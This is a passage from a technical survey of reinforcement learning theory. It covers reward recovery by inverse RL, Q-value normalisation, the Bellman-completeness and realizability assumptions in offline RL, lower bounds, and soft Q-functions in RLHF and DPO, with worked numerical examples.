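Li and colleagues suggest different choices for this class in the two versions of their paper. The workshop version has "a (pre-trained) neural network or a random forest", while the version posted in July 2023 has "a class of neural networks or kernel functions". The later wording is more exact, because a single pre-trained network is one function and becomes a class only once the analyst decides which of its weights may change.

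The method, which Li and colleagues call DCPPO, works backwards from the last step. At each step it does the following:

1. It fits the Q-function to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:
$$\hat Q_h=\arg\max_{Q\in\mathcal{M}_h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[Q(s_h^i,a_h^i)-\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s_h^i,a')}\Big].$$
2. It turns the fitted Q-values into choice probabilities, $\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\propto e^{\hat Q_h(s,a)}$, and averages the Q-values with these probabilities to get the value of each state, $\hat V_h(s)=\sum_a\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
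3. It finds the reward by regression, with a penalty $\lambda\rho(r)$ that discourages needlessly complicated functions:
$$\hat r_h=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{M}_h}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big(r(s_h^i,a_h^i)+\gamma\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)-\hat Q_h(s_h^i,a_h^i)\Big)^2+\lambda\rho(r).$$

The regression is based on a rearranged Bellman equation, in which the reward equals the Q-value minus the expected discounted value of the next state. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so the differences $\hat Q_h-\gamma\hat V_{h+1}$ vary around the reward, and the regression averages out this variation.

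A second algorithm then plans with the recovered reward. Again working backwards, it estimates the value of the next state by regression, adds the recovered reward, and subtracts a penalty that is large where data are scarce. It picks the action with the highest result. The planner does not discount future rewards, however much the person did, because its objective is the total reward over all $H$ steps.

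The two halves of Assumption 3.1 are used in different steps. The likelihood step needs $Q_h\in\mathcal{M}_h$ because the truth has to be among the candidates, just as the likelihood argument for comparisons needed $r^*\in\mathcal{M}$. The regression step needs $r_h\in\mathcal{M}_h$. Li and colleagues use a single class for both steps, though each step could have its own. The Q-function is usually harder to contain than the reward. A reward might depend only on the length of the current reply, while the Q-value also depends on how the user will react and what the person will do then. Planning also requires the class to represent the expected next value of the functions the planner produces.

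Fitting Q to the choices alone also avoids a known bias that arises when Q is chosen to minimise the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. Kang shows that this average equals the true squared error plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. That variance depends on Q, so minimising the sum favours Q-functions whose values vary little, even with unlimited data. In the reward regression, $\hat V_{h+1}$ is already fixed, so the variance is the same for every candidate reward and does not bias the choice between them.

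### A worked example with an exit

Suppose an operator handles support requests and can either ask the user for details or close the request. If the operator asks, the user always replies, and the operator then either writes an answer or closes the request. Closing earns no reward and ends the episode, so its Q-value is 0.

Out of 1,000 requests, the operator asks for details in 700 and then answers 511 of those, which is 73%. At the last step, the Q-value of answering is $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx1$. As nothing follows, this is also its reward. The value of the state is $0.73\times1+0.27\times0=0.73$. At the first step, the operator asks 70% of the time, so asking has a Q-value of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. Its reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

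$$r(\text{ask})\approx0.85-0.73\,\gamma.$$

If the operator is fully far-sighted ($\gamma=1$), the reward for asking is about 0.12. If the operator considers only the present step ($\gamma=0$), the reward is 0.85, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it is 0.48. All three pairs of $\gamma$ and reward fit the record equally well. The algorithm doesn't estimate $\gamma$, so the analyst must supply it, and a wrong value can make the recovered reward seven times too large.

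The Q-function in this calculation describes the operator's behaviour. With $\gamma=1$, the best policy would always answer after asking, so asking would be worth $0.12+1=1.12$. The operator's Q-value is only 0.85 because the operator will close 27% of the requests at the next step. Assumption 3.1 concerns the operator's Q-function, so a class could contain the optimal Q-function and still fail the assumption.

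The other convention for state values includes the random shocks. Under it, the last state has value $\log(1+e)\approx1.31$, and at $\gamma=1$ the recovered reward for asking is $-0.47$ instead of 0.12.

### How much data the Q-function needs

Theorem 3.3 gives two bounds for the likelihood step. Let $N_h$ be the covering number of $\mathcal{M}_h$ for a distance of $1/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step $h$,

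$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_h}\big[\|\hat\pi_h-\pi_h\|_1^2\big]\le C\,\frac{\log(HN_h/\delta)}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_h}\big[\|\hat Q_h-Q_h\|_1^2\big]\le C\,H^2e^{2H}|\mathcal{A}|^2\,\frac{\log(HN_h/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute errors over the actions, and the averages run over the states in the data. The first bound concerns predictions of what the person will do, and it has the same form as the bound for comparisons. The second bound concerns Q-values, and it is much weaker:

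| | $H=5$ | $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{2H}$ | 22,000 | 485 million |
| $H^2e^{2H}$ | 551,000 | 49 billion |
| Chance of an exit when the only other action has a Q-value of $H$ | 1 in 149 | 1 in 22,027 |

Doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 steps therefore multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by about 88,000, even if the class stays the same size.

The exponential arises for the same reason as the factor $\kappa$ in the bounds for comparisons. As the last row shows, a person who strongly prefers one action almost never takes the other, and at $H=10$ a thousand trajectories would probably contain no exits. The workshop version of the theorem has the smaller factor $H^2e^H$ and no dependence on the number of actions. Even the later version seems to slightly understate this dependence. Its proof takes $e^{-H}$ as the lowest probability an action can have, but with Q-values between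 0 and $H$ the lowest is $1/(1+(|\mathcal{A}|-1)e^H)$. Correcting this would not change the exponential dependence on $H$.

Li and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is avoidable. The factor depends on the horizon only because the horizon sets the range of Q-values that the class allows. With rewards of at most 1, a person with $\gamma=0.5$ has Q-values below $1/(1-\gamma)=2$, however long the task. If the class is restricted to that range, the same proof gives $e^4\approx55$ in place of $e^{2H}$. So the method should need far less data for short-sighted people than the theorem suggests. The difficult case is a far-sighted person who nearly always chooses the best action, because their choices give almost no evidence of how bad the alternatives are.

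None of this affects an analyst who only wants to imitate the person, because the bound on choice probabilities has no exponential factor. Kang and colleagues note that every solution of the reward-recovery problem also solves the imitation problem, but the reverse is false because imitation does not require the Bellman equation to hold.

### Where the guarantees stop

Theorem 3.3 covers any class with a finite covering number, which can include neural networks with bounded weights, provided that training finds the maximum of the likelihood. The theorems about the reward and the final policy cover fewer classes. Analysing the reward regression requires knowing what kind of function the expected next value is, and this depends on the estimated choice probabilities, which are exponentials of the fitted Q-function. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the analysis to linear classes here, and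 later to kernel classes.

For a linear class with $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times

$$\Big(\sqrt{\lambda d}+(1+\gamma)\,He^H|\mathcal{A}|\,d\sqrt{\log(nH/\lambda\delta)}\Big)\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{(\Lambda_h+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. The last factor is small when the data contain many actions with similar features, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if they cover all directions. The planner uses a multiple of this factor as its penalty. If the data cover the best policy, and the expected next value is always linear in the features, then the learned policy's loss is at most a constant times

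$$(1+\gamma)\,|\mathcal{A}|\,d^{3/2}H^2e^H\sqrt{\frac{\log(dHn/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Li and colleagues compare this bound with the one for pessimistic planning from observed rewards and find that the two nearly match, apart from the factor $|\mathcal{A}|e^H$. That factor is so large that, even with the constant, $d$, $|\mathcal{A}|$, $1+\gamma$ and the logarithm all set to 1, the bound needs 551,000 trajectories to fall below $H$, the greatest possible loss, when $H=5$, and 49 billion when $H=10$.

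A kernel class is like a linear class with possibly infinitely many features, whose importance declines along a sequence of eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, or only finitely many are nonzero, the loss again shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ under good coverage. If they fall only like $j^{-\mu}$, the rate is $n^{\kappa^*-1/2}$, where $\kappa^*$ depends on $\mu$, the dimension of the inputs and the size of the kernel's eigenfunctions. For one-dimensional inputs and bounded eigenfunctions, $\kappa^*=\frac1{\mu+1}+\frac1{\mu-1}$. At $\mu=5$, $\kappa^*$ is 0.42 and the bound on the loss shrinks very slowly with more data; at $\mu=4$, it is 0.53 and the bound grows, so it gives no guarantee.

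The reward and policy theorems thus don't cover the neural networks and random forests that the two versions suggest. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also describes the analysis as one of linear decision processes. The theorems can still apply if the analyst freezes a pre-trained network and fits only its last layer, because the class is then linear. But both the reward and the Q-function must be linear in features that the network learned for some other purpose.

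Other work has extended guarantees for the reward, though not for the final policy, to wider classes. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward in turn with neural networks. It bounds the error in the reward, but assumes that the estimated log-probabilities are accurate for every state and action, along with several technical conditions on the networks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires accuracy only on average over the data and allows any classifier and any regression method. When the regression class cannot represent the updated Q-functions exactly, its bound has an extra term for the approximation error. The bound also contains a factor $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the lowest probability of any action, so it is still loose when some actions are rare.

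### The action whose Q-value is zero

Li and colleagues fix the level of the Q-function by setting $Q(s,a_0)=0$ for some action $a_0$ in every state. This convention is harmless for the likelihood step alone, but combined with their other assumptions it restricts the kinds of task that the theorems cover, even though they remark that it "does not affect our further analysis".

To see this, write out the Bellman equation for $a_0$:

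$$0=r(s,a_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big].$$

Rewards are never negative, so neither term can be negative, and both must be zero. If $\gamma>0$, every state that can follow $a_0$ therefore has value zero. A state's value is an average of its Q-values that gives every action positive weight, so all the Q-values in these states are zero, as are all later rewards. So $a_0$ must in effect end the task. It must also have the lowest Q-value in every state, so the person takes it least often. Closing a request fits this description, but many tasks have no such action.

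Suppose that the analyst imposes the convention anyway. Let $c(s)=Q(s,a_0)$ be the true Q-value of the chosen action. The likelihood step then returns $Q(s,a)-c(s)$, which predicts exactly the same choices. Since the choice probabilities sum to one, the value of each state falls by $c(s)$ as well. The recovered reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\big[Q(s,a)-c(s)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')-c(s')\big]=r(s,a)-c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

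Geng and colleagues derive the same distortion for their own estimator. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ in this way.

Whether the distortion matters depends on how the planner discounts. If it uses the person's own $\gamma$, the added terms cancel from one step to the next until only $-c(s_1)$ is left, which is the same for every policy. But the planner of Li and colleagues doesn't discount. Over a whole trajectory the added terms then come to

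$$-c(s_1)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=2}^{H}c(s_h).$$

For $\gamma<1$, the reward used for planning includes a spurious penalty in every later state where $a_0$ is valuable. If $c$ is the same in all states at a given step, every policy receives the same penalty and the best policy does not change. If $c$ varies between states, the ranking of policies can change.

For example, suppose an assistant can send a short or a long reply at each of two steps. After a vague question, a short reply asks what the user meant. It earns 0, and the user clarifies, after which a reply of either length earns 0.8. A long first reply tries to cover every possible meaning. It earns 0.5, and the user leaves, so nothing more follows. The data come from a person with $\gamma=0.5$, and the analyst sets the Q-value of short replies to zero:

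| Choice | True reward | Person's Q-value | Q-value under the convention | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short first reply | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long first reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either reply after clarification | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the true rewards, starting with the short reply earns a total of 0.8 and starting with the long one earns 0.5. Under the recovered rewards, the totals are 0 and 0.1, so the planner picks the long reply and loses 0.3. More data would not help, because the fitted choice probabilities are already correct. All the numbers in the table are within the range that Assumption 3.1 allows, so the analyst could not detect the error from the output.

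Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action instead of its Q-value. In Rust's study, the action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies in advance. Geng and colleagues study airlines that decide which routes to enter, and they assume that an airline earns nothing from a route it stays out of. Neither action is an exit, since the bus goes back into service with its new engine and the airline can enter the route later. Both actions may therefore have Q-values well above or below zero.

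Knowing the true reward of one action in every state is enough to correct the mistake in the example. Suppose the analyst knows that a short reply earns 0 at first and 0.8 after a clarification. The choices after a clarification show no preference, so both replies there have a Q-value of 0.8. The short first reply then has a Q-value of $0+0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The long one is 0.1 higher, at 0.5, and because nothing follows it, its reward is also 0.5. The analyst has now recovered the true rewards. Setting the reward of short replies to zero in every state by convention would have led to the same mistake as before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states the general rule that the normalisation is irrelevant for comparing policies as long as the discount factor and the transitions stay the same, but matters once either changes.

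The same paper shows that the reward can be recovered even when no single action has a known reward, as long as the analyst knows the average reward in each state under some fixed mix of actions. An analyst can sometimes estimate this average from a separate record of outcomes. In a simulation with 20 actions, the method used 2,500 trajectories of choices and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes that did not show which actions had led to them. The recovered reward had a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the same method used one action's known reward instead of outcome data. *Deep PQR*, which learns the level of the Q-function only from the occasions when people took the reference action, had an error of 2.25.

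## Why containing the true Q-function is not enough

An analyst who has recovered a reward still has to find a policy that maximizes it. This requires the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, which assumes that every later choice will be the best one, rather than the Q-function of the person in the data. A class containing $Q^*$, together with plenty of varied data, generally isn't enough to learn $Q^*$, even though the corresponding assumption was enough for rewards. A comparison between two responses is direct evidence about their rewards, but a record of a single step doesn't show a Q-value, because most of the reward that a Q-value counts comes from later steps.

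### Fitted Q-iteration

Suppose the data are records $(s,a,r,s')$ of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the learner cannot collect more. For any candidate function $f$, the Bellman backup is

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big].$$

With $\gamma<1$, $Q^*$ is the only function that equals its own backup. Fitted Q-iteration looks for it by repeated regression. It starts from any $f_0$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$, and in round $k$ it computes

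$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sum_{i}\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\big[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s_i',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$

In ordinary regression the targets are measurements. Here only $r_i$ is measured, and the rest of the target is computed from the previous guess, $f_{k-1}$. Round $k$ therefore fits a function to $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ rather than to $Q^*$. Realizability guarantees that the class contains $Q^*$, but the class may not contain $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ when $f_{k-1}$ is wrong.

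The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness: for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, the backup $\mathcal{T}f$ is also in $\mathcal{F}$. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitted Q-iteration then comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible total reward, given a number of records of order

$$\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

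The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair at that step to how often the pair appears in the data. Apart from the powers of $1-\gamma$, the bound resembles those for rewards, with the logarithm of the class size in the numerator.

### How a larger class can be worse

Completeness behaves differently from realizability when the class grows. Take the earlier example of the vague question, with $\gamma=1$, and suppose that the user now always clarifies when asked. Asking still earns nothing by itself. Consider $Q^*$ and a wrong function $g$:

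| | Ask | Guess | Short, after clarification | Long, after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $g$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Backup of $g$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The class $\{Q^*\}$ is complete because the Bellman backup of $Q^*$ is $Q^*$ itself. Adding a function $g$ whose backup is neither $Q^*$ nor $g$ gives a class that still contains $Q^*$ but is no longer complete.

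Suppose the data contain 100 guesses and 100 clarifying questions, followed by 50 short and 50 long answers. If fitted Q-iteration starts from $g$, its targets are the numbers in the last row. $Q^*$ misses the target for asking by 0.5 in 100 records, a total squared error of 25. The function $g$ misses the target for short answers by 0.5 in 50 records, a total of 12.5. The method therefore picks $g$ in every round, and the resulting policy guesses, losing 0.4 per exchange. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change this. Adding the backup of $g$ to the class restores completeness, and the method then reaches $Q^*$ in two rounds.

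A bigger neural network is more likely to contain $Q^*$, but completeness requires the class to also contain the Bellman backup of each function the network adds. Chen and Jiang consider classes that sort states into groups and give every state in a group the same values. They show that such a class is complete exactly when, for each action, any two states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Realizability requires only that states in the same group have the same optimal Q-values.

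In this small example, the analyst could have compared each candidate with its own backup. Because the transitions are deterministic, this would have correctly selected $Q^*$, which has an error of zero. When transitions are random, the bias described earlier makes this comparison favour functions whose values vary little. Chen and Jiang correct the bias with a second class $\mathcal{G}$ that must contain the backup of every function in $\mathcal{F}$. This assigns the two roles of the original class to separate classes, but it does not remove the stronger assumption.

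### Lower bounds that hold for every method

Chen and Jiang conjectured that, without completeness, realizability and coverage are not enough for any method that observes states only through the values the candidate functions assign to them. They could not prove it, and they showed why the usual proof fails. Such proofs construct a large family of tasks and show that the learner cannot tell them apart. But a learner that knows the family can compute the Q-functions and backups of all its members, which gives it two classes that automatically satisfy completeness. It can then learn from a number of records proportional to the logarithm of the family's size.

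Two later papers proved lower bounds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the conjecture for a fixed set of data. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved its bounds for a planner that has a simulator.

| | Foster and colleagues | Weisz and colleagues |
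|---|---|---|
| Access to the task | A fixed set of records | Queries about any state and action |
| What the class contains | The Q-function of every policy | $Q^*$, linear in $d$ known features |
| Size of the class | Two functions | $d$ weights |
| Coverage | $C\le16$ | Not an issue |
| Number of actions | Two | Exponential in $d$ |
| Data needed | At least of order $S^{1/3}$ for $S$ states | At least of order $\min(e^{cd},2^H)$, for a constant $c$ |

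The first result holds even under assumptions that favor the learner, which only has to decide which of two functions is $Q^*$. For a guarantee like the one for fitted Q-iteration, the number of records needed could not depend on the number of states $S$, but here a million times more states requires at least a hundred times more data. The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach, and spurious correlations between these and the reachable states make it hard for the learner to determine how the task works. The result extends to tasks of only three steps.

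One might object that real data come from real policies and so contain no unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, in which the number of records must be at least of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

where $C$, now an upper limit on the coverage coefficient, is at least 64. This is a weaker obstacle. At $C=64$ the middle term is 4, so the theorem rules out almost nothing, while at $C=640$ it is about a million. Foster and colleagues also point out that the same premises do suffice if the learner can interact with the task, starting from states in the data. The barrier is specific to learning from a fixed record.

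A simulator does not always remove the difficulty, however, when the class contains only $Q^*$ and not the Q-functions of other policies. In a construction by Weisz and colleagues, one secret action is the best in every state. The actions have feature vectors nearly at right angles to each other, so trying one action reveals very little about the rest. At the first step, the secret action is better than any other by at least 0.25. If the planner never tries it, the only information about which action it is comes from a random reward at the last step, and the chance of that reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The planner must therefore either try a large share of the actions or sample the last step often enough to detect this rare reward.

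With 3,001 features and 50 steps, the constants in the proof give about 15 billion actions and at most a one-in-two-billion chance of receiving the final reward. A planner that guarantees a loss below 0.07 then needs at least 150 million queries in the worst case. Only the last reward is random, and this small amount of noise makes an otherwise easy problem intractable. If that reward were deterministic, like the transitions and earlier rewards, an earlier method that Weisz and colleagues cite would make at most $d$ suboptimal choices over any number of episodes.

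One natural algorithm works backwards from the last step, fitting a linear function at each step to targets based on the function fitted for the next step. Its error can grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ per step, where $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features, the error can grow by a factor of about 10 per step, or 100,000 over five steps.

### What to assume instead of completeness

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) assumes only realizability of the class, but requires better data. Its method compares candidate functions in pairs. To compare $f$ with $f'$, it rounds the values of both and groups together all state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. The functions that are constant on each group form a new class, which contains both $f$ and $f'$ up to rounding. If one of them is $Q^*$, then $Q^*$ is the only function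 that one round of fitted Q-iteration over the new class leaves unchanged, up to rounding. The method runs one round from $f$ and measures how far the result is from $f$. The score of $f$ is the largest such distance over all choices of $f'$, and the method selects the function with the lowest score.

In the example above, $Q^*$ and $g$ are both constant on the group consisting of asking and the short answer. Starting from $g$, the targets are 0.5 for the 100 questions and 1 for the 50 short answers. They average 0.67, so $g$ changes from its value of 0.5 and fails the test, while $Q^*$ does not change. A comparison between two functions may be meaningless when neither is $Q^*$, but this does no harm, because every wrong function is also compared with $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ passes all its own tests. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states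 the idealised result that only $Q^*$ has a score of zero if the candidates include $Q^*$ and the data cover every state and action.

The required coverage is stronger than in the result of Foster and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. Every action must be reasonably frequent in every state, and no action may make a next state much more likely than it is in the data. The method also needs more data, of order $C^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/\big(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8\big)$, so halving the permitted loss takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times under completeness. Because the tournament compares every pair of candidates, it cannot train a neural network, but it can choose between a few dozen networks already trained. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) describes a simpler tournament for estimating the value of a given policy. It needs data of order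 only $1/\varepsilon^2$, but its coverage assumptions are not directly comparable.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, weaken the coverage assumption instead, and pay for it with a second class. Their data need to cover only one good policy. One class must contain a value function $v$. The other must contain a density ratio $w(s,a)$, which says how much more often the good policy visits a state-action pair than the data do. The method solves

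$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[v(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\big(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\big)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\phi(w(s,a))\big].$$

The first two terms come from treating visit frequencies as the unknowns. Under any policy, visits to each state must equal arrivals there, and $v$ is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. The last term uses a convex function $\phi$ to penalise departure from the data. Both classes must contain the solution of this penalised problem, but neither has to be closed under backups. The number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised policy grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, and the number needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$.

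The proof depends on the penalty. Suppose that two first actions have the same optimal value, but one of them leads to a state missing from the data, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Without the penalty, the objective is the same for both first actions, even with unlimited data. The method may pick the one that leads to the missing state and then pick the action that earns 0. This is another reason to use a penalty like the one RLHF places on distance from the reference policy.

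The added class for density ratios also explains how the method avoids the lower bound. In Foster and colleagues' construction, a class containing the right ratio would have to be so large that its size alone would account for the extra data. The difficulty now lies in assuming that the class contains the right density ratio, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a given network can represent one.

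A third option is to stop using estimates as targets. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) has one bound for refining value estimates with Monte Carlo returns, which are observed total rewards, and another for refining them with temporal differences, which use the current estimates as targets. Only the temporal-difference bound contains a term for how far backups fall outside the class.

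### What a recent guarantee for online RLHF assumes

Some theorems about learning from human comparisons also assume completeness. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies a learner that draws a Q-function at random in each round, in proportion to how well each candidate explains the comparisons so far. The learner acts on that function, and a person compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. After $T$ rounds the total loss is at most of order $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

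The theorem assumes both realizability and completeness for an enlarged class that also contains every mixture of functions the random draws might produce. If the original class is linear, the enlarged class is too. For a general finite class, Feng and Fu note that the enlarged class may grow with the number of possible data sets, up to $2^T$, in which case the bound on total loss grows as fast as $T$ and guarantees nothing. They leave violations of completeness to future work. They also assume known transition probabilities, which are needed to compute a trajectory's reward from a Q-function, but suggest that estimates would be enough.

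The bound also contains the factor $\kappa$ from the earlier bounds for comparisons. Feng and Fu give $\kappa$ as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but by their definition it is about 22,000 when $H=10$ and total rewards can range from 0 to $H$.

### Text generation as a special case

Some of these problems do not arise with language models. Token-level transitions are deterministic, so there are no transition probabilities to learn, and comparing a candidate Q-function with its own Bellman backup introduces no bias. Each reward function also determines its own Q-function, so if a class of reward functions contains the true one, the class of corresponding Q-functions contains the true Q-function. However, a network of practical size may not be able to represent these Q-functions.

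Coverage of all policies, however, is infeasible. A policy can write one particular response with certainty, so the coefficient $C$ must be at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous even for short texts. Chen and Jiang prove that a better analysis cannot remove this problem. Their example is a tree in which each action adds a branch and only the ends of branches earn rewards. Text generation has the same structure. Every end gives a reward half the time, except for one that does so slightly more often. Even with realizability, completeness and the freedom to choose where to collect data, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to the number of ends to find the better one. Guarantees for language models therefore have to assume that similar texts have similar rewards and that the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often.

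### The soft Q-function as a forecast

With the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the relevant function is the soft Q-function. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write it in a form $q^*$ that leaves out the reference model's own log-probability, so that the soft Q-function given earlier equals $q^*+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, $a$ the next token, and $s'$ the text with $a$ appended. Then

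$$q^*(s,a)=\begin{cases} r^*(x,y) & \text{if } a \text{ ends the response } y,\\[4pt] \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s')}\Big[e^{q^*(s',a')/\beta}\Big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the optimal policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{q^*(s,a)/\beta}$. Substituting the recursion into itself until the response ends gives, for every token but the last,

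$$q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s')}\Big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The value of a partial response is thus a kind of average of the final rewards over all the ways the reference model might finish it. It is close to the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and to the best possible reward when $\beta$ is small.

Suppose the assistant has written one sentence that answers a factual question. Stopping there earns a reward of 1, and adding paragraphs earns 0. The reference model stops 20% of the time and otherwise adds paragraphs. At $\beta=0.5$ the value of this partial response is $0.5\log(0.2e^2+0.8)\approx0.41$. If the reference model stopped half the time, the value would be 0.72 under the same reward function.

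The policy's probabilities contain these values. Rafailov and colleagues show that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the soft value of the text so far. For every token except the last, the reward is zero and the log-ratio is simply the change in value. In the example, the optimal policy stops 65% of the time instead of 20%, and $0.5\log(0.65/0.2)\approx0.59$, which is the reward of 1 minus the value of 0.41. Continuing has a log-ratio of $-0.41$ after multiplication by $\beta$. DPO therefore also produces a score for each token, although its data compare only whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple search for likely continuations under a DPO policy gave better responses than ordinary sampling from it. But the scores are correct only if the policy class contains $\pi^*$.

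### Why the Q-function can be harder to represent than the reward

A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must act on $q^*$ at every token, before the rest of the response exists. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution to a long sum, checking a finished solution takes only arithmetic, but the value of a half-written one depends on how likely the reference model is to complete it correctly, given the mistakes it tends to make. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's target is therefore more complex than the reward model's. They think this helps explain why a small reward model is often good enough in practice while a small policy is not, and they cite InstructGPT, which combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

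The argument depends on generating text token by token. If the policy instead chooses among whole responses and the reward is linear, the same weights describe the reward and the policy, as in the linear theory above, and neither is harder to learn than the other.

To show that the difference can matter even when both classes contain the truth, Shi and colleagues construct a task with responses of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The true reward is

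$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\theta^*\!\cdot\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1\!\cdot\psi(a,b),$$

where each $\psi$ is a vector of $d$ features, $\theta^*$ has only $k$ nonzero weights, and $e_1$ picks out a single feature. Both methods know the weights for the second token, so they only have to learn those for the first. The reward model has to find $\theta^*$. The policy has to represent $q^*$, which adds to $\theta^*\!\cdot\psi(a)$ a forecast of the second token's contribution. That forecast depends on the reference model, and in this construction it involves many features. The weights that the reward model has to find are sparse, while those of the policy are dense.

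Error here means the mean squared error in reward gaps over the $n$ compared pairs. With high probability, a reward model restricted to $k$ nonzero weights has an error of order at most $k\log d/n$. DPO has an error of order $d/n$, and once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, no other estimator of the same policy model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For $d=4{,}000$ and $k=20$, $k\log d$ is about 166, so ignoring constants, the reward model's error is smaller by a factor of about 24.

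There are two reasons to expect a smaller advantage in practice. First, Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a good reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,000 features, this reduces the factor to between 1.6 and 2.9. Second, the $k\log d/n$ rate applies to an estimator that may have to search through sets of $k$ features. The paper also analyses a computationally efficient alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but proves only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for it. When $n$ is above $d^2$, where the lower bound for DPO applies, this is larger than $d/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the efficient method, although that method may do better than its bound. The proof also covers only two tokens.

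An experiment by Shi and colleagues is consistent with the theorem. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set, once as a reward model and once with DPO. Both versions reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. With fewer comparisons, the reward model was better than the reward implied by the DPO policy at judging both which response was better and which was safer. The experiment did not test whether sparsity was the cause.

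## How neural networks fit the assumption

Today's reward models and policies are neural networks. The term "neural network" can refer to at least three model classes, and the true reward may belong to one but not another. Realizability may therefore hold for only some of these classes, even though neural networks are flexible enough to make it seem plausible.

### Three classes with one name

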